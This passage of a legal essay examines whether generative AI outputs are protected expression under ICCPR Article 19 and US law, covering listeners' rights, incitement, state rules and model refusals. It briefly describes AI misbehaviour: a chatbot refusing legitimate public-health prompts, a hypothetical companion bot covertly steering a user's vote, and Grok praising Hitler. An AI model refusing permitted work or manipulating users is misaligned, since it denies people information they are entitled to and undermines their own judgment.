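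Bassini concludes that the Court could review any measure that limits what generative AI produces, much as it reviews restrictions on other online content. The state would have to meet a test much like the one in Article 19(3). Some measures would pass, and Bassini mentions rules against defamatory outputs and bans on language models in school examinations. He also accepts that some uses of generative AI are not expression, just as many uses of the internet are not.

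The European cases contain the idea of a right to accurate information, which a government could use against users. In its 1979 *Sunday Times* judgment, about an article on the drug thalidomide, the Court referred to the public's right to be "properly informed". It dropped the word "properly" in later cases, and has since insisted on accuracy mainly for information from public authorities and for public broadcasting. If the Court revived a general right to accurate information, a government might claim that it had a duty, as well as a power, to suppress a chatbot's errors. Bassini treats the existence of such a right as an open question.

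People had made the television programmes in the Swedish case and the YouTube videos in *Cengiz*, so Bassini extends the European cases to AI outputs by analogy. The analogy is good for the right to receive, because the Court closely examined what the applicants had lost and barely considered who had made it.

### *Lamont* and *Mandel*

The First Amendment does not mention listeners, so the US Supreme Court had to infer their rights. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) traces these rights to a 1943 decision that struck down an Ohio town's ban on ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets.

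*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is the case most directly relevant to chatbots. A federal law required the Post Office to hold foreign mail that officials considered communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. When Corliss Lamont, a New York pamphleteer, learned that the Post Office was holding his copy of the *Peking Review*, he sued instead of requesting it. The Court struck down the law because it burdened Lamont's own rights, since many people would be afraid to tell the government that they wanted such material. In the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech*, Eugene Volokh notes that the Court had never before struck down a federal statute on First Amendment grounds. He argues that a law forbidding AI systems to generate communist propaganda would interfere with the rights of users who wanted to read it. *Lamont* would also support a challenge to a milder measure,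 such as requiring users to register with a ministry before a chatbot may discuss the president.

Lamont did not have to show that a publisher in Peking had First Amendment rights. *The Listener's First Amendment* cites Justice William Brennan's separate opinion, in which he noted that the addressees would have struggled if their case had depended on the senders' rights.

Sunstein relies mainly on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The Attorney General had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. As a foreigner seeking entry, Mandel had no First Amendment right to come, but the Court agreed that the case involved the professors' right to hear him. The government argued that they could read his books or listen to recordings, but the Court answered that this overlooked the particular qualities of "sustained, face-to-face debate, discussion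 and questioning". Similarly, if a government banned chatbot satire and argued that users could buy a satirical magazine instead, they could reply that they cannot question a magazine or ask it for another verse.

But the professors lost, because the Court deferred to Congress's power over immigration and asked only for a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, which it thought the Attorney General had given. Sunstein regards that result as peculiar to immigration and puts more weight on the Court's having recognised the listeners' rights at all. This is a fair reading, although the case also shows that recognising those rights may do little to protect listeners when judges are inclined to defer. Sunstein argues strongly that the First Amendment should protect people who want to hear from AI, but he says that whether it does is still an unanswered question.

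In April 2023, Chinese regulators proposed rules that would forbid companies from generating negative statements about the nation's leaders. Sunstein thinks it would be "abhorrent" if the First Amendment let Congress do the same, and he bases his objection on the rights of people who want to hear the statements, after ruling out two alternatives. He doesn't think it is enough to say that such a law abridges speech whoever is speaking, because somebody's rights must be at stake. He also doubts that the law would violate the rights of the people who built the system, just as he doubts that silencing Frankenstein's monster would violate Dr Frankenstein's rights.

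Volokh and colleagues give further examples of speakers whose own rights are doubtful or non-existent. In a 1974 case on the censorship of prisoners' letters, the US Supreme Court did not need to decide what rights the prisoners had, because the censorship also restricted the rights of people outside who wrote to them and received their letters. American courts have held in other contexts that the dead have no constitutional rights, but a government that banned Machiavelli's books would still violate the rights of his readers.

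Lawrence Lessig doubts that listeners' rights are enough to protect AI outputs. He cites *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), in which a court upheld a law barring foreigners who live temporarily in the United States from spending money to influence elections. Benjamin Bluman lost even though many Americans might have wanted to read his campaign flyers. Volokh and his co-authors reply that *Bluman* depends on special rules about foreigners' part in American self-government and leaves *Lamont* intact. Their reply is convincing, because the United States' reason for keeping foreigners out of its elections would not justify keeping ideas from its citizens.

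A more serious weakness is that nobody meant to say anything in the lines about the peacock. Mandel, the prisoners, the editors in Peking and Machiavelli may have lacked rights that an American court would enforce, but they all meant to say something. Karl Mannheim and Jeffery Atik therefore argue that the right to hear extends only to what human beings communicate. Atkinson and colleagues similarly argue that if outputs are not speech, there is no speech for users to have a right to receive. The American precedents do not refute these arguments, because they establish that listeners can have a right when the speaker has none, but not that they can have one when there has never been a speaker. Whether the right extends that far depends on why the law protects listeners.

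### A novel by Tolstoy and a novel by an algorithm

In *Authorship, Disrupted* (2017), the American law professor Margot Kaminski compared a government suppressing a political novel by Tolstoy with a government suppressing a political novel by an algorithm. She thought both acts of censorship were equally troubling from the reader's perspective. On this view, the test is whether the work reads as speech to its audience.

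Readers lose something extra when the censored author is Tolstoy. He served at the siege of Sevastopol, and his sketches of it are valuable partly because he was there. An algorithm's account would not be eyewitness testimony. But in *War and Peace* Tolstoy also argues at length that great men do not direct history, and a reader can weigh that argument without caring who made it. Kaminski's comparison therefore holds for ideas, stories and jokes, but holds less well for reports whose value depends on a witness. A ban on an algorithm's reports would still deprive readers of something, though less than a ban on a witness's reports would.

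In *Siri-ously 2.0* (2017), Massaro, Norton and Kaminski considered machines that could think, which were then hypothetical, and found a "surprising lack of humanness" at the core of American free-speech law. They argued that courts and scholars increasingly justify protecting speech by its value to listeners and by the need to constrain government, and that neither justification requires a human source.

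Self-development is the justification that most obviously needs a speaker, at least when it means what people gain by expressing themselves. Norton treats speakers' autonomy as the exception to the general emphasis on listeners in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners*. But people also develop by reading. An apprentice who spends a year questioning a chatbot about Buddhism may change how she lives, even though the chatbot has not expressed a self. *Could There Be Free Speech for Electronic Sheep?* (Bartow 2017) recalls that the scholar Edwin Baker defended human liberty as the First Amendment's central purpose. That view counts heavily against rights for machines, but the apprentice is human, and choosing what to read is part of her liberty.

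The democratic justification has two versions. One holds that free expression serves democracy by informing voters, so a voter who asks a chatbot how her government handled a drought benefits directly. The other, advanced by Robert Post and others, puts more emphasis on citizens taking part in public discussion, and a chatbot is not a citizen. The difference matters for mass posting. Norton cites evidence that Russian bots targeted American voters in 2016, and observes that people can use cheap and plentiful speech to drown out others. Unlike an answer to one voter's question, thousands of automated posts may make it harder for citizens to hear one another.

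Free expression is also supposed to help people find the truth, and Volokh and his co-authors discuss a passage in which John Stuart Mill seems to want a human speaker. Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who "actually believe them" and will defend them in earnest. A chatbot that argues against compulsory voting may believe nothing, but a student can look for flaws in an argument whether or not anyone believes it. As Volokh and his co-authors point out, nobody thinks the law should deny protection to a devil's advocate or to someone who impartially recounts other people's views.

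As Bassini argues, distrust of government is equally relevant whether or not there is a speaker. So among the main justifications for protecting expression, only the speaker's self-expression and the participatory version of the argument from democracy depend on a human source. The others explain why a reader should be able to complain about the loss of text that nobody meant, and that explanation is a better answer to Mannheim and Atik than any of the precedents.

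### Does the right to receive need a willing speaker?

A government could argue that a chatbot is not willing to impart anything, so its users have nothing to receive. It could quote two cases in support. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from a man who lost a job at a naval museum after a security check and was not allowed to see what the secret police had recorded about him. The Court held that freedom to receive information basically prevents a government from blocking information "that others wish or may be willing to impart to him". The US Supreme Court had similarly written in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976) that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker".

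Both courts were concerned with a different problem. Leander wanted the state to hand over a file it preferred to keep, and the European Court explained why a right to receive information did not oblige the state to do so. In the Virginia case, consumers challenged a state law that stopped pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. The pharmacists were willing to advertise, and the US Supreme Court let the consumers rely on their own interest in the prices. Willingness in these cases means that a source is prepared to release the information, and does not obviously mean that someone composed the words or had them in mind.

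A developer that offers its chatbot to the public is willing for users to receive its answers, even those its staff could not have predicted. If the president then forbids answers that mock him, he stops a user from receiving something the developer was willing to provide. Her position is closer to that of the Virginia consumers than to Leander's. The government could still point out that *Leander* refers to what others wish to "impart", which would again raise the question of whether a company can impart text that its staff have never read.

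The European Court has also moved some way beyond *Leander*. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), two police departments refused to give a human rights group the names of court-appointed defence lawyers. The Court found a violation because the group needed the names for a public debate about how the police chose such lawyers. The decision creates only a limited right of access to official information, but it shows that a right to receive can sometimes prevail over an unwilling source, at least when the source is a public body.

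The objection is even weaker under Article 19, because the freedom to seek information does not depend on finding someone willing to provide it. The Human Rights Committee had accepted a right to official records in *Toktakunov* five years before the Hungarian case. The willing-speaker principle still limits the user's claim, however. If the developer does not want its model to write satire, the user can no longer say that the president is blocking her access to a willing source.

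### Would every stream of data count?

If people have a right to receive whatever informs them, it is hard to see where the right ends. It could extend to the readings a thermostat sends to a boiler, a lift's floor announcements, and a slot machine's display of a losing result. Atkinson and colleagues fear that protecting outputs would let companies challenge ordinary laws on product liability, privacy and consumer protection.

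Sunstein tests the point with the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that displays answers such as "Don't count on it" when someone shakes it. He imagines a law requiring the toy to answer favourably whenever anyone asks about the president's decisions or chances of re-election. Sunstein thinks his reasoning clearly implies that such a law would be unconstitutional. Although people learn little from a Magic Eight Ball, the law would have no purpose except to promote the president.

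The example suggests a way to limit the argument. Massaro and colleagues, as Bassini quotes them, would ask "whether the government intends to target speech" rather than whether an activity is speech. This test would catch an order to hide the boiler's emissions from the family that owns it, because the order is aimed at what the family can learn, but not a safety rule that makes the thermostat shut off the boiler at 90 degrees. Massaro and colleagues admit, however, that distrust of government supplies "no meaningful limiting principles" of its own, and that judges would still sometimes have to decide what speech is. A government may also have mixed motives, as when it bans a companion app partly to protect children and partly because the app's characters mock ministers.

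Another limit is that Article 19 rights belong to people. Nobody is seeking or receiving information when two machines exchange data that no one wants to read, or when an AI agent reorders printer paper. Coverage is broad once a person wants the information, but the drawback is smaller than Atkinson and colleagues suggest. The government has to give a reason for keeping information from people, and it can readily do so for most safety and privacy laws.

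### What if the output manipulates its reader?

Norton accepts that listeners' interests support coverage of machine speech, but argues that they can also support regulating it. People who control the systems that produce this speech may know more than their listeners and use that advantage to deceive, manipulate or coerce them. Listeners can also want incompatible things. Trolls enjoy abusive posts because the targets do not, so a law that only added up what listeners wanted would handle harassment poorly.

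The reasons for protecting people as readers do not extend easily to hidden manipulation. If a chatbot secretly steers a user towards the governing party, she never sought the steering, and it leaves her less able to judge for herself. The company would therefore find it hard to defend the steering by citing her right to receive it, and a government may have good grounds to regulate it. This does not mean she has no right to receive the rest of the conversation.

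As a modest remedy, Norton proposes letting governments require truthful disclosure that a machine produced a message. People often judge a message by its source, so disclosure gives them more information without removing any. Such a rule usually benefits readers, though a speaker who wanted to stay anonymous could object to it.

Norton also warns that companies can end up using a right that exists for listeners. In the Virginia case, the Supreme Court protected advertising because consumers needed to know drug prices. American companies have since used that line of cases to challenge privacy laws and rules that would have required them to tell consumers more. Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive when it asked a court to dismiss a suit over a user's death. The ICCPR's individual complaints procedure makes this harder because a company cannot bring a complaint, so a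 reader has to come forward and say what she has lost.

### What the reader's right leaves open about the developer

Volokh and his co-authors think it may be unnecessary to decide whether developers have rights of their own, because users' rights are enough. Users' rights are enough if the president bans satirical outputs. It is less clear that they are enough if he forbids developers to train models on the archives of an opposition newspaper. Users would eventually receive different answers, but they could not say which ones they had lost, and a court might find their complaint too speculative. A developer that regarded its choice of training data as editorial could object immediately.

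Developers' claims as speakers and users' claims as recipients also differ when a government requires additions to an output. If it required every chatbot to display a crisis line's number after a conversation about suicide, a developer might complain of compelled speech, but a user could hardly say that the number had deprived her of information. She would have a better complaint if the government required every answer about the economy to praise the president, because the praise would distort the answer she had sought. The right to receive information therefore gives users more reason to object to propaganda than to useful additions, whereas a developer that claims every output as its own speech has reason to resist both.

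People's right to receive outputs does not oblige a company to keep supplying them. If a developer retires a model because it is unprofitable, users have no obvious complaint against the state under Article 19. If the developer withdraws the model after a private phone call from a minister, users have a much stronger complaint, provided they can prove that the call took place.

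## How far may a government restrict outputs that are covered?

Even if a user establishes that she has a right to receive the satirical poem, the government can still try to justify a ban under Article 19(3), and for some outputs it should succeed.

Suppose a parliament passes two laws. One requires chatbots to refuse any request for criticism of election officials during a campaign. The other forbids anyone to use AI to make or share a sexual image of a real person without that person's consent. Both laws restrict outputs because of their content, but only the law on sexual images has a good chance of passing the three-part test.

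### Two laws under the three-part test

The text of a law must make clear to people what it forbids, and "criticism" is too vague to do that. If a chatbot says that a polling station opened two hours late, that may be a statement of fact, a criticism of the official in charge, or both. A developer that cannot tell which will train its model to avoid the whole subject. Parliament could define the word more tightly, so vagueness alone need not defeat the election law. The sexual-image law should also define what makes an image sexual, how recognisable the person must be, and whether consent to one image covers others.

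A developer with only partial control over a generative model's outputs cannot fully adjust its conduct to even a precise law. A law that fined developers for every forbidden image, however careful they had been, would require something nobody knows how to do. But a developer can comply with a duty to test its model, filter its outputs and act on complaints.

The law must also have an aim that the treaty allows. The government would probably say that the election law protects the right to vote. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that aim and would let a state protect voters from intimidation or coercion, but not in ways that impede political debate. Protecting officials from threats is also legitimate, but protecting them from criticism is not among the aims the treaty lists. If a law covers all criticism but does not mention threats, people may suspect that parliament wanted to protect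 officials from criticism.

The sexual-image law has the obvious aim of protecting privacy, honour and reputation, all covered by Article 17 of the ICCPR. Parliament would be wise to rely on this aim rather than on public morals, because the Committee does not let a state define morals from a single social or religious tradition. A law about consent protects the person in the picture without restricting a novelist who wants help with a love scene, as a law about decency might.

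The election law fails the necessity test. If a voter asks a chatbot whether the head of the election commission was right to reject 4,000 postal ballots, and it summarises the arguments on both sides, the government would have to show what harm follows from that summary. The government may reasonably fear that chatbots will invent stories of fraud and that crowds will believe them, but it could instead forbid false statements about when and where to vote, prosecute threats and publish its own figures. The UN Human Rights Committee has accepted one narrow restriction of this kind, South Korea's limit on political polls shortly before a vote. But no redrafting would save the election law's ban on criticism, because in the Committee's view, punishing a media outlet solely for criticising the government can never be necessary, and a state may not bar an information system from publishing material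 solely because it criticises the government.

For the sexual-image law, the connection between the output and the harm is direct. A label reading "AI-generated" does not help a teacher whose colleagues know the picture is fake and pass it around anyway. Suing is slow, and the victim often cannot find out who made the image. So the state has a strong argument that nothing milder than a prohibition would work.

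Whether the prohibition is proportionate depends on exactly what it covers. In 2012 the artist Brett Murray painted South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, in the pose of a Lenin poster with his genitals exposed. A law against "sexual images of real people" might stop an image generator from producing anything similar, even though the painting was political satire that nobody could have mistaken for a photograph. Limiting the law to realistic images would largely solve that problem. OpenGlobalRights reports a similar objection to American deepfake proposals, many of which would have covered computer-generated film scenes and obvious parodies of officials. Penalties also matter, because a person who makes an image and deletes it does far less harm than one who sends it to the victim's employer. Parliament would go too far if it banned all image generators because some people misuse them.

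A government might argue that outputs deserve less weight in this balance than a person's own words. This argument is more persuasive against ten thousand automated posts than against one answer to one voter. The Committee does tell states to consider the form of expression and how it is spread. But it values political criticism highly because it contributes to public debate, and the summary about the postal ballots helps the voter take part in that debate even though no person wrote it.

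### Incitement when nobody meant it

Article 19 of the ICCPR permits states to restrict some expression, but Article 20(2) requires them to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The prohibition must still pass the three-part test.

The best-known guidance on applying it is the Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted in Morocco in October 2012 after UN workshops on four continents. It appears in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The plan does not bind states, but courts and campaigners often use its six factors for deciding when expression is serious enough to be a crime:

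- Context: the social and political conditions when the person spoke.
- Speaker: the person's standing with the audience.
- Intent: whether the person meant to incite. Negligence and recklessness are not enough.
- Content and form: how direct and provocative the words were, and in what style.
- Extent: how public the words were, how often the speaker repeated them, and how many people they reached.
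- Likelihood: whether there was a reasonable probability of action against the group, even if none followed.

In July 2025, after xAI had changed Grok's instructions, the chatbot praised Hitler in posts on X. A court could judge the context, content and likely effect of those posts much as it would for a human author. Extent, meaning how many people the speech reaches, needs some care with chatbots, because a model may generate the same attack on a minority in thousands of private conversations with one user each. A court should probably count those conversations together.

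The speaker and intent factors are hard to apply to a chatbot. The experts had in mind speakers such as politicians or preachers, whose followers may act on what they say. A chatbot has no followers in that sense, although some users trust it because they think it is impartial. The experts also read "advocacy" and "incitement" as requiring a purpose, and no court has a way to establish that a model has one. A court could instead treat a human as the speaker and assess that person's intent, and there are three obvious candidates.

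The intent may come from the user. If a man has a chatbot write a leaflet urging his neighbours to drive a religious minority out of the district, and he hands it out, he is the speaker and the intent is his. Using a chatbot makes no more difference than using a printer. But a woman who asks a chatbot why rents are rising and gets a tirade against the same minority has no such intent.

The developer could also have the necessary intent. A political movement that trained a chatbot to spread hatred would have it, even if it could not predict a single sentence the chatbot would produce. Most developers want to avoid spreading hatred and are at worst careless. If xAI merely failed to foresee what its new instructions would do, it was negligent or reckless, which the Rabat experts do not consider sufficient for the crime.

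The court could also look to whoever publishes the output. This is usually the best place to start, because incitement is a public act and someone has normally chosen to make the output public. The publisher's intent matters, since the experts distinguish advocacy from the mere "distribution or circulation of material". A reporter who reproduces one of Grok's posts to show what happened is not inciting anyone. When an account posts automatically, the company that operates it is the publisher. If its staff learn of a post calling for violence and leave it up, that is some evidence of intent, though they may only have been slow to act.

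The state can still act against outputs that would incite hatred if a person had meant them, even though nobody did. It should do so without attributing a motive to the model. OHCHR sets out the experts' recommendation to separate expression that is criminal from expression that may justify only a civil suit or an administrative sanction. A regulator could therefore order a company to take down the posts and correct the model's instructions without convicting anyone of incitement, provided the order passed the three-part test.

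### Can a state restrict outputs to protect opinions?

The Joint Declaration of 2025 treats manipulative AI as a threat to the absolute right to form opinions. *Violations in the Shell* (2026), Amnesty International's briefing on the human rights costs of generative AI, makes a related argument from Article 18, which protects freedom of thought. It draws on a 2021 report by Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief. Shaheed described three ways to violate that freedom: coercing people, altering their brains directly, and manipulating how they understand things. With manipulation, it matters a good deal whether someone is exploiting an imbalance of power.

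States have a sound argument for acting when a company interferes with how a person forms an opinion. For example, a company might study a lonely man's messages to learn when he is most suggestible, then have its companion chatbot recommend a political party at those moments. States have a duty to protect people from private conduct of that kind.

But Amnesty International goes further, contending that a system's predictive suggestions may amount to coercion and that repeated exposure to synthetic content and biased outputs can shape beliefs without the user's awareness. It is hard to accept that a suggestion is coercive when the user can ignore it. Repeated exposure may well shape beliefs in this way, but so does exposure to newspapers, school textbooks and relatives. The UN Human Rights Committee reads freedom of opinion as including a right to change one's mind freely, at any time and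 for any reason. A voter who stops supporting the president because a chatbot persuaded her has exercised that right, as long as she knew roughly what was going on.

A state that bans outputs to protect people's opinions is restricting expression, so the ban has to pass the three-part test like any other restriction. A government could exploit the broader version to argue that a ban on "manipulative" outputs needs no balancing because it protects the absolute right to hold opinions. But that right is absolute in the sense that the state may never interfere with anyone's opinions, which does not exempt restrictions on expression from the test.

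Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which Amnesty quotes, is a useful model because it is fairly narrow. It forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It would cover a chatbot that secretly steered pensioners into ruinous loans, but not one that openly argued against the president. Secret political steering is a harder case because it is difficult to say what significant harm a person suffers by voting differently. A duty to disclose the steering would address most of the concern, and a government could abuse it less easily than a ban.

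### Government rules on outputs in 2026

China's rules on what a model may generate are among the most extensive. Its main measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and remain in force. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025) compared how six jurisdictions protect free expression in generative AI and ranked China last at 12 per cent, below India at 58.5 per cent.

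According to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), an article by the state news agency Xinhua, Chinese regulators had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts by September 2026 in a campaign against AI misuse. The campaign's targets include false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and content that infringes the rights of minors. Providers of chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen have also tightened their review of training data and outputs.

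China signed the ICCPR in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the treaty does not bind it on the mainland. If it did, each of China's rules would have to be judged separately. The government could probably defend action against face-swapping accounts that impersonate people, and much of the September 2025 labelling rule, which requires AI-generated material to carry a visible or embedded identifier. However, OpenGlobalRights warns that making AI-produced speech traceable can expose people who need to remain anonymous. The duty to uphold socialist values would fail because it is too vague to follow and because protecting an ideology is not an aim listed in Article 19(3). The total of 5.61 million removals is little indication of how many were justified, because a state must show the specific threat in each case.

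The United States has instead tried to influence outputs through its own purchasing. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma to keep out. The White House budget office issued guidance that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. No court is known to have ruled on the order.

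The order does not stop a developer from selling any model to the public, and a tax office is entitled to want an accurate chatbot. Conditions on public contracts are not suspect in themselves, and the UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR officeholders want states to require human rights due diligence before they buy AI. Article 19 becomes relevant if the government uses its money to influence what the public can read. Procurement could have that effect if a developer finds it too expensive to maintain two versions of a model and gives the public the version the government prefers. The UN Human Rights Committee has no rule on buying software, but it warns states not to use media subsidies or government advertising in ways that impede free expression. The order is also less neutral than its wording suggests, because it names a dogma from only one side of American politics. It is defensible as a rule for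 the government's own tools, but it would be much harder to defend if an agency cancelled a contract because the developer's public chatbot had mocked the president.

Another recent Chinese measure covers companion chatbots. Five agencies issued rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026, with the stated aim of protecting national security, the public interest and people's rights, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Providers must assess a service's safety and report to provincial regulators before launch. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that they must do so again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month.

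Sewell Setzer's death shows why a government might want such assessments, and a duty to check how a companion responds to a suicidal teenager would probably pass the three-part test. The content rules are less likely to pass. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes a draft that would have barred companions from generating content that endangers national security, insults people or involves "illegal religious activities". Under such a rule, a believer might be unable to discuss an unregistered church with her companion, and the state would struggle to show that the conversation harmed anyone. An assessment before launch can also turn into a licence. The Committee wants the criteria for licensing broadcasters to be objective, clear and transparent, and companion services need the same protection from officials who dislike what the characters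 might say.

### Amnesty International's proposed ban

Amnesty International's proposed ban is harder to judge than one that protects a president's dignity, because Amnesty is a respected human rights group and wants the ban to protect other human rights. It asks states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems built by "unlawful web scraping", meaning the mass collection of training data from the web without safeguards against taking personal data without consent. The ban would also cover standalone systems that have shown patterns of discrimination. Amnesty's researchers examined the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney, DeepSeek and others, and concluded that such systems depend on mass invasions of privacy.

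A state that adopted the ban would have to justify it under the three-part test, which the UN Human Rights Committee applies to restrictions on the operation of online information systems, including search engines. Amnesty could object that the ban does not restrict expression because it concerns how a company built its product, not what the product generates, much as a city can close a print shop that breaks fire regulations. But the ban would still take the most popular chatbots away from hundreds of millions of people.

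The aim is plainly legitimate, because Article 17 protects privacy and people do not lose that right merely by posting a photograph publicly. Amnesty's comparison with facial recognition is also fair, because developers of both technologies have collected personal data in bulk without consent.

Legality is a problem, but it can be fixed. Amnesty International's press release *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) defines unlawful scraping as the bulk collection of training data through the web. The briefing adds wording about protection against non-consensual collection. A developer that carefully removed personal data would still be breaking the law under the first definition, but might not be under the second. The ban on systems with "patterns of discrimination" is even vaguer. Researchers can find some bias in almost any large model, so a ministry could choose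 which ones to close.

To show that a restriction is necessary, the state would have to explain why milder measures would not work. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes many such measures in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a version for public consultation. The guidelines allow a company to scrape personal data for training if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data and does not override the rights of the people concerned. To meet those conditions, a developer can exclude certain sites and categories of data, use synthetic data where possible, and delete or anonymise what it does not need. It can also try to stop the model from repeating memorised data. OpenAI told Amnesty International that it already excludes sources that aggregate large amounts of personal information and trains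 its models to decline requests for private details. Amnesty did not verify this.

Amnesty makes the serious objection that rules for future scraping do little about the data developers have already used. But a regulator can still act against individual companies. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Italians lost the chatbot only temporarily, though critics may think the regulator was too lenient with OpenAI.

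Amnesty's proposed ban covers only standalone products, which further weakens the case that it is necessary. It would exempt products in which generative AI is an added feature, such as a word processor with an optional writing assistant. That assistant may run on the same model as a banned chatbot, trained on the same scraped photographs and posts. If the model's existence violates privacy, it does so in both products, but the ban would remove only the chatbot, where users most directly ask questions and receive answers.

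Amnesty's briefing largely overlooks those users. It sets out the right to seek and receive information, but its analysis of how generative AI affects free expression considers only harms, such as automated moderation that removes legitimate posts and biased training data that narrows what people can say. It does not weigh what a cook, a student or a dissident would lose. Amnesty recommends small language models as a less intrusive technology, but it also describes them as highly specialised, so they would not easily replace a chatbot that can discuss subjects as different as droughts, tenancy agreements and poems.

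The proposal would therefore probably fail on necessity and proportionality as a general ban with immediate effect. A more conditional law could succeed. It might forbid further scraping without safeguards, give developers a deadline to deal with the personal data in existing models, and let a court suspend a system whose developer refused. Other UN experts have taken positions closer to this kind of law. The UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR officeholders want consent and compensation to be part of the basis for collecting training data, but they do not ask states to ban the resulting chatbots. Tendayi Achiume, a former special rapporteur on racism whom Amnesty cites in support, contemplated in 2020 outright bans on some technologies, but only until states or companies could mitigate the risks.

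## What does each answer imply when a model refuses?

Suppose the user asks for her satirical poem about the president, but this time the chatbot replies that it does not write satire about serving heads of state and offers a neutral summary of his career instead. The company may have chosen that rule itself, a minister may have called to ask for it, or a statute may require it. She gets the same reply in each case, but whether she has a claim, and against whom, depends on who caused the refusal and whose expression the poem would have been.

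### If outputs are the developer's expression

On this view the refusal is an editorial choice, like a magazine rejecting a cartoon, and a law forbidding it would risk compelling speech. The classic American case is *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). The newspaper had criticised Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his replies. A state law entitled candidates to answer such attacks free of charge, but the US Supreme Court unanimously struck it down because it intruded on the editors' choice of what to print.

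A chatbot produces work on request, so *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) may be a closer comparison. The Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. She objected to the message and was willing to design other things for gay customers. But Colorado had conceded that each website would be expressive and would be her own original work. An AI developer would have to prove both points about a poem, even though none of its staff would write or read it.

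xAI is making a broader version of this argument. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the company sued in April over a law requiring safeguards against discrimination by automated tools, for example in employment decisions. xAI complains that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". It calls building a model an "expressive act" and cites *303 Creative*, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, draws on *Hurley* (1995), in which the organisers of a Boston parade could exclude a gay group despite a state anti-discrimination law, even though they had no single message of their own. The case was paused while legislators reworked the law, according to ChatAI's *xAI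 vs. Colorado*, and no ruling on the merits has emerged.

xAI's argument is better suited to a rule about satire than to a hiring tool. A program that ranks job applicants performs a task for an employer, and a duty to check whether it marks down women does not obviously make anyone say anything.

The ICCPR's counterpart to the rule against compelled speech is the freedom not to express one's opinion, which people have but companies do not. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write satire because an employee wrote a rule against it, and parliament then orders every chatbot to write satire on request. The employee could object that the state had overridden her decision. She would find it harder to show that a satirical poem written for a stranger made her profess an opinion, unless her organization had built the chatbot to represent a cause, as a political party or a monastery might.

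Some refusals are more like faults than choices. In 2025 the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic worked promptly to solve the problem once it learned of it. A company that treats a refusal as a fault can hardly defend it as editorial judgement, so a law requiring the company to correct such faults would compel little or no speech.

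### If outputs are the user's expression or protected for their recipients

If the poem would have been the user's expression, the refusal denies her a means of expressing herself. Article 19 lets her choose her medium, but it does not oblige anyone to supply it. In *Hertzberg v. Finland* (1982), Finland's state-controlled broadcaster had censored programmes about homosexuality. Torkel Opsahl, a member of the Human Rights Committee, wrote in a separate opinion that access to media run by others is always more limited than freedom of expression in general. In his view, an operator could deny access for reasons that would not pass the three-part test.

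How much a user loses when a model refuses depends on what she could do without it. The woman who wants a poem can write one herself, though it may take her all evening. A man who has relied on a model since his stroke to turn his notes into sentences may be unable to publish his criticism of the president.

If Article 19 protects outputs for the sake of their recipients, the refusal limits the user's access to information. Her complaint is harder to sustain because a company that declines to write satire is not a willing source, and it is not withholding a poem that already exists. The complaint would be stronger if she had asked for facts. For example, a tenant who asks how long she has to appeal against an eviction may miss the deadline if the chatbot declines all legal questions and she does not know where else to look. The Council of Europe warns that badly designed filters can amount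 to undue influence or, at worst, censorship, and that automated guardrails are particularly likely to harm free expression when they miss the context of parody or satire.

### If outputs are no one's expression

On this view the user has no free-expression complaint about losing the poem and has to rely on other law. Consumer law helps her if the company misled her. A firm may owe her a refund if it charges $20 a month for an assistant it advertises as willing to discuss anything, then blocks every question about politics. But the firm can avoid misleading her by stating the limit in its advertisement, so consumer law does not guarantee her access to satire.

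Discrimination law applies when a company treats some users worse than others. In its 2004 general comment, the UN Human Rights Committee said that states must protect people from discrimination, including by private parties, in basic areas of life such as work and housing. A chatbot that helped with job applications unless the applicant had a Kurdish name would fall under that duty, while one that refused to write satire for anyone would not. A chatbot that mocked the opposition leader but not the president is a harder case, because its rule treats politicians differently but is the same for every user. A user would have to show that the rule disadvantaged people who share her political opinions, and national laws on private services often do not cover political opinion.

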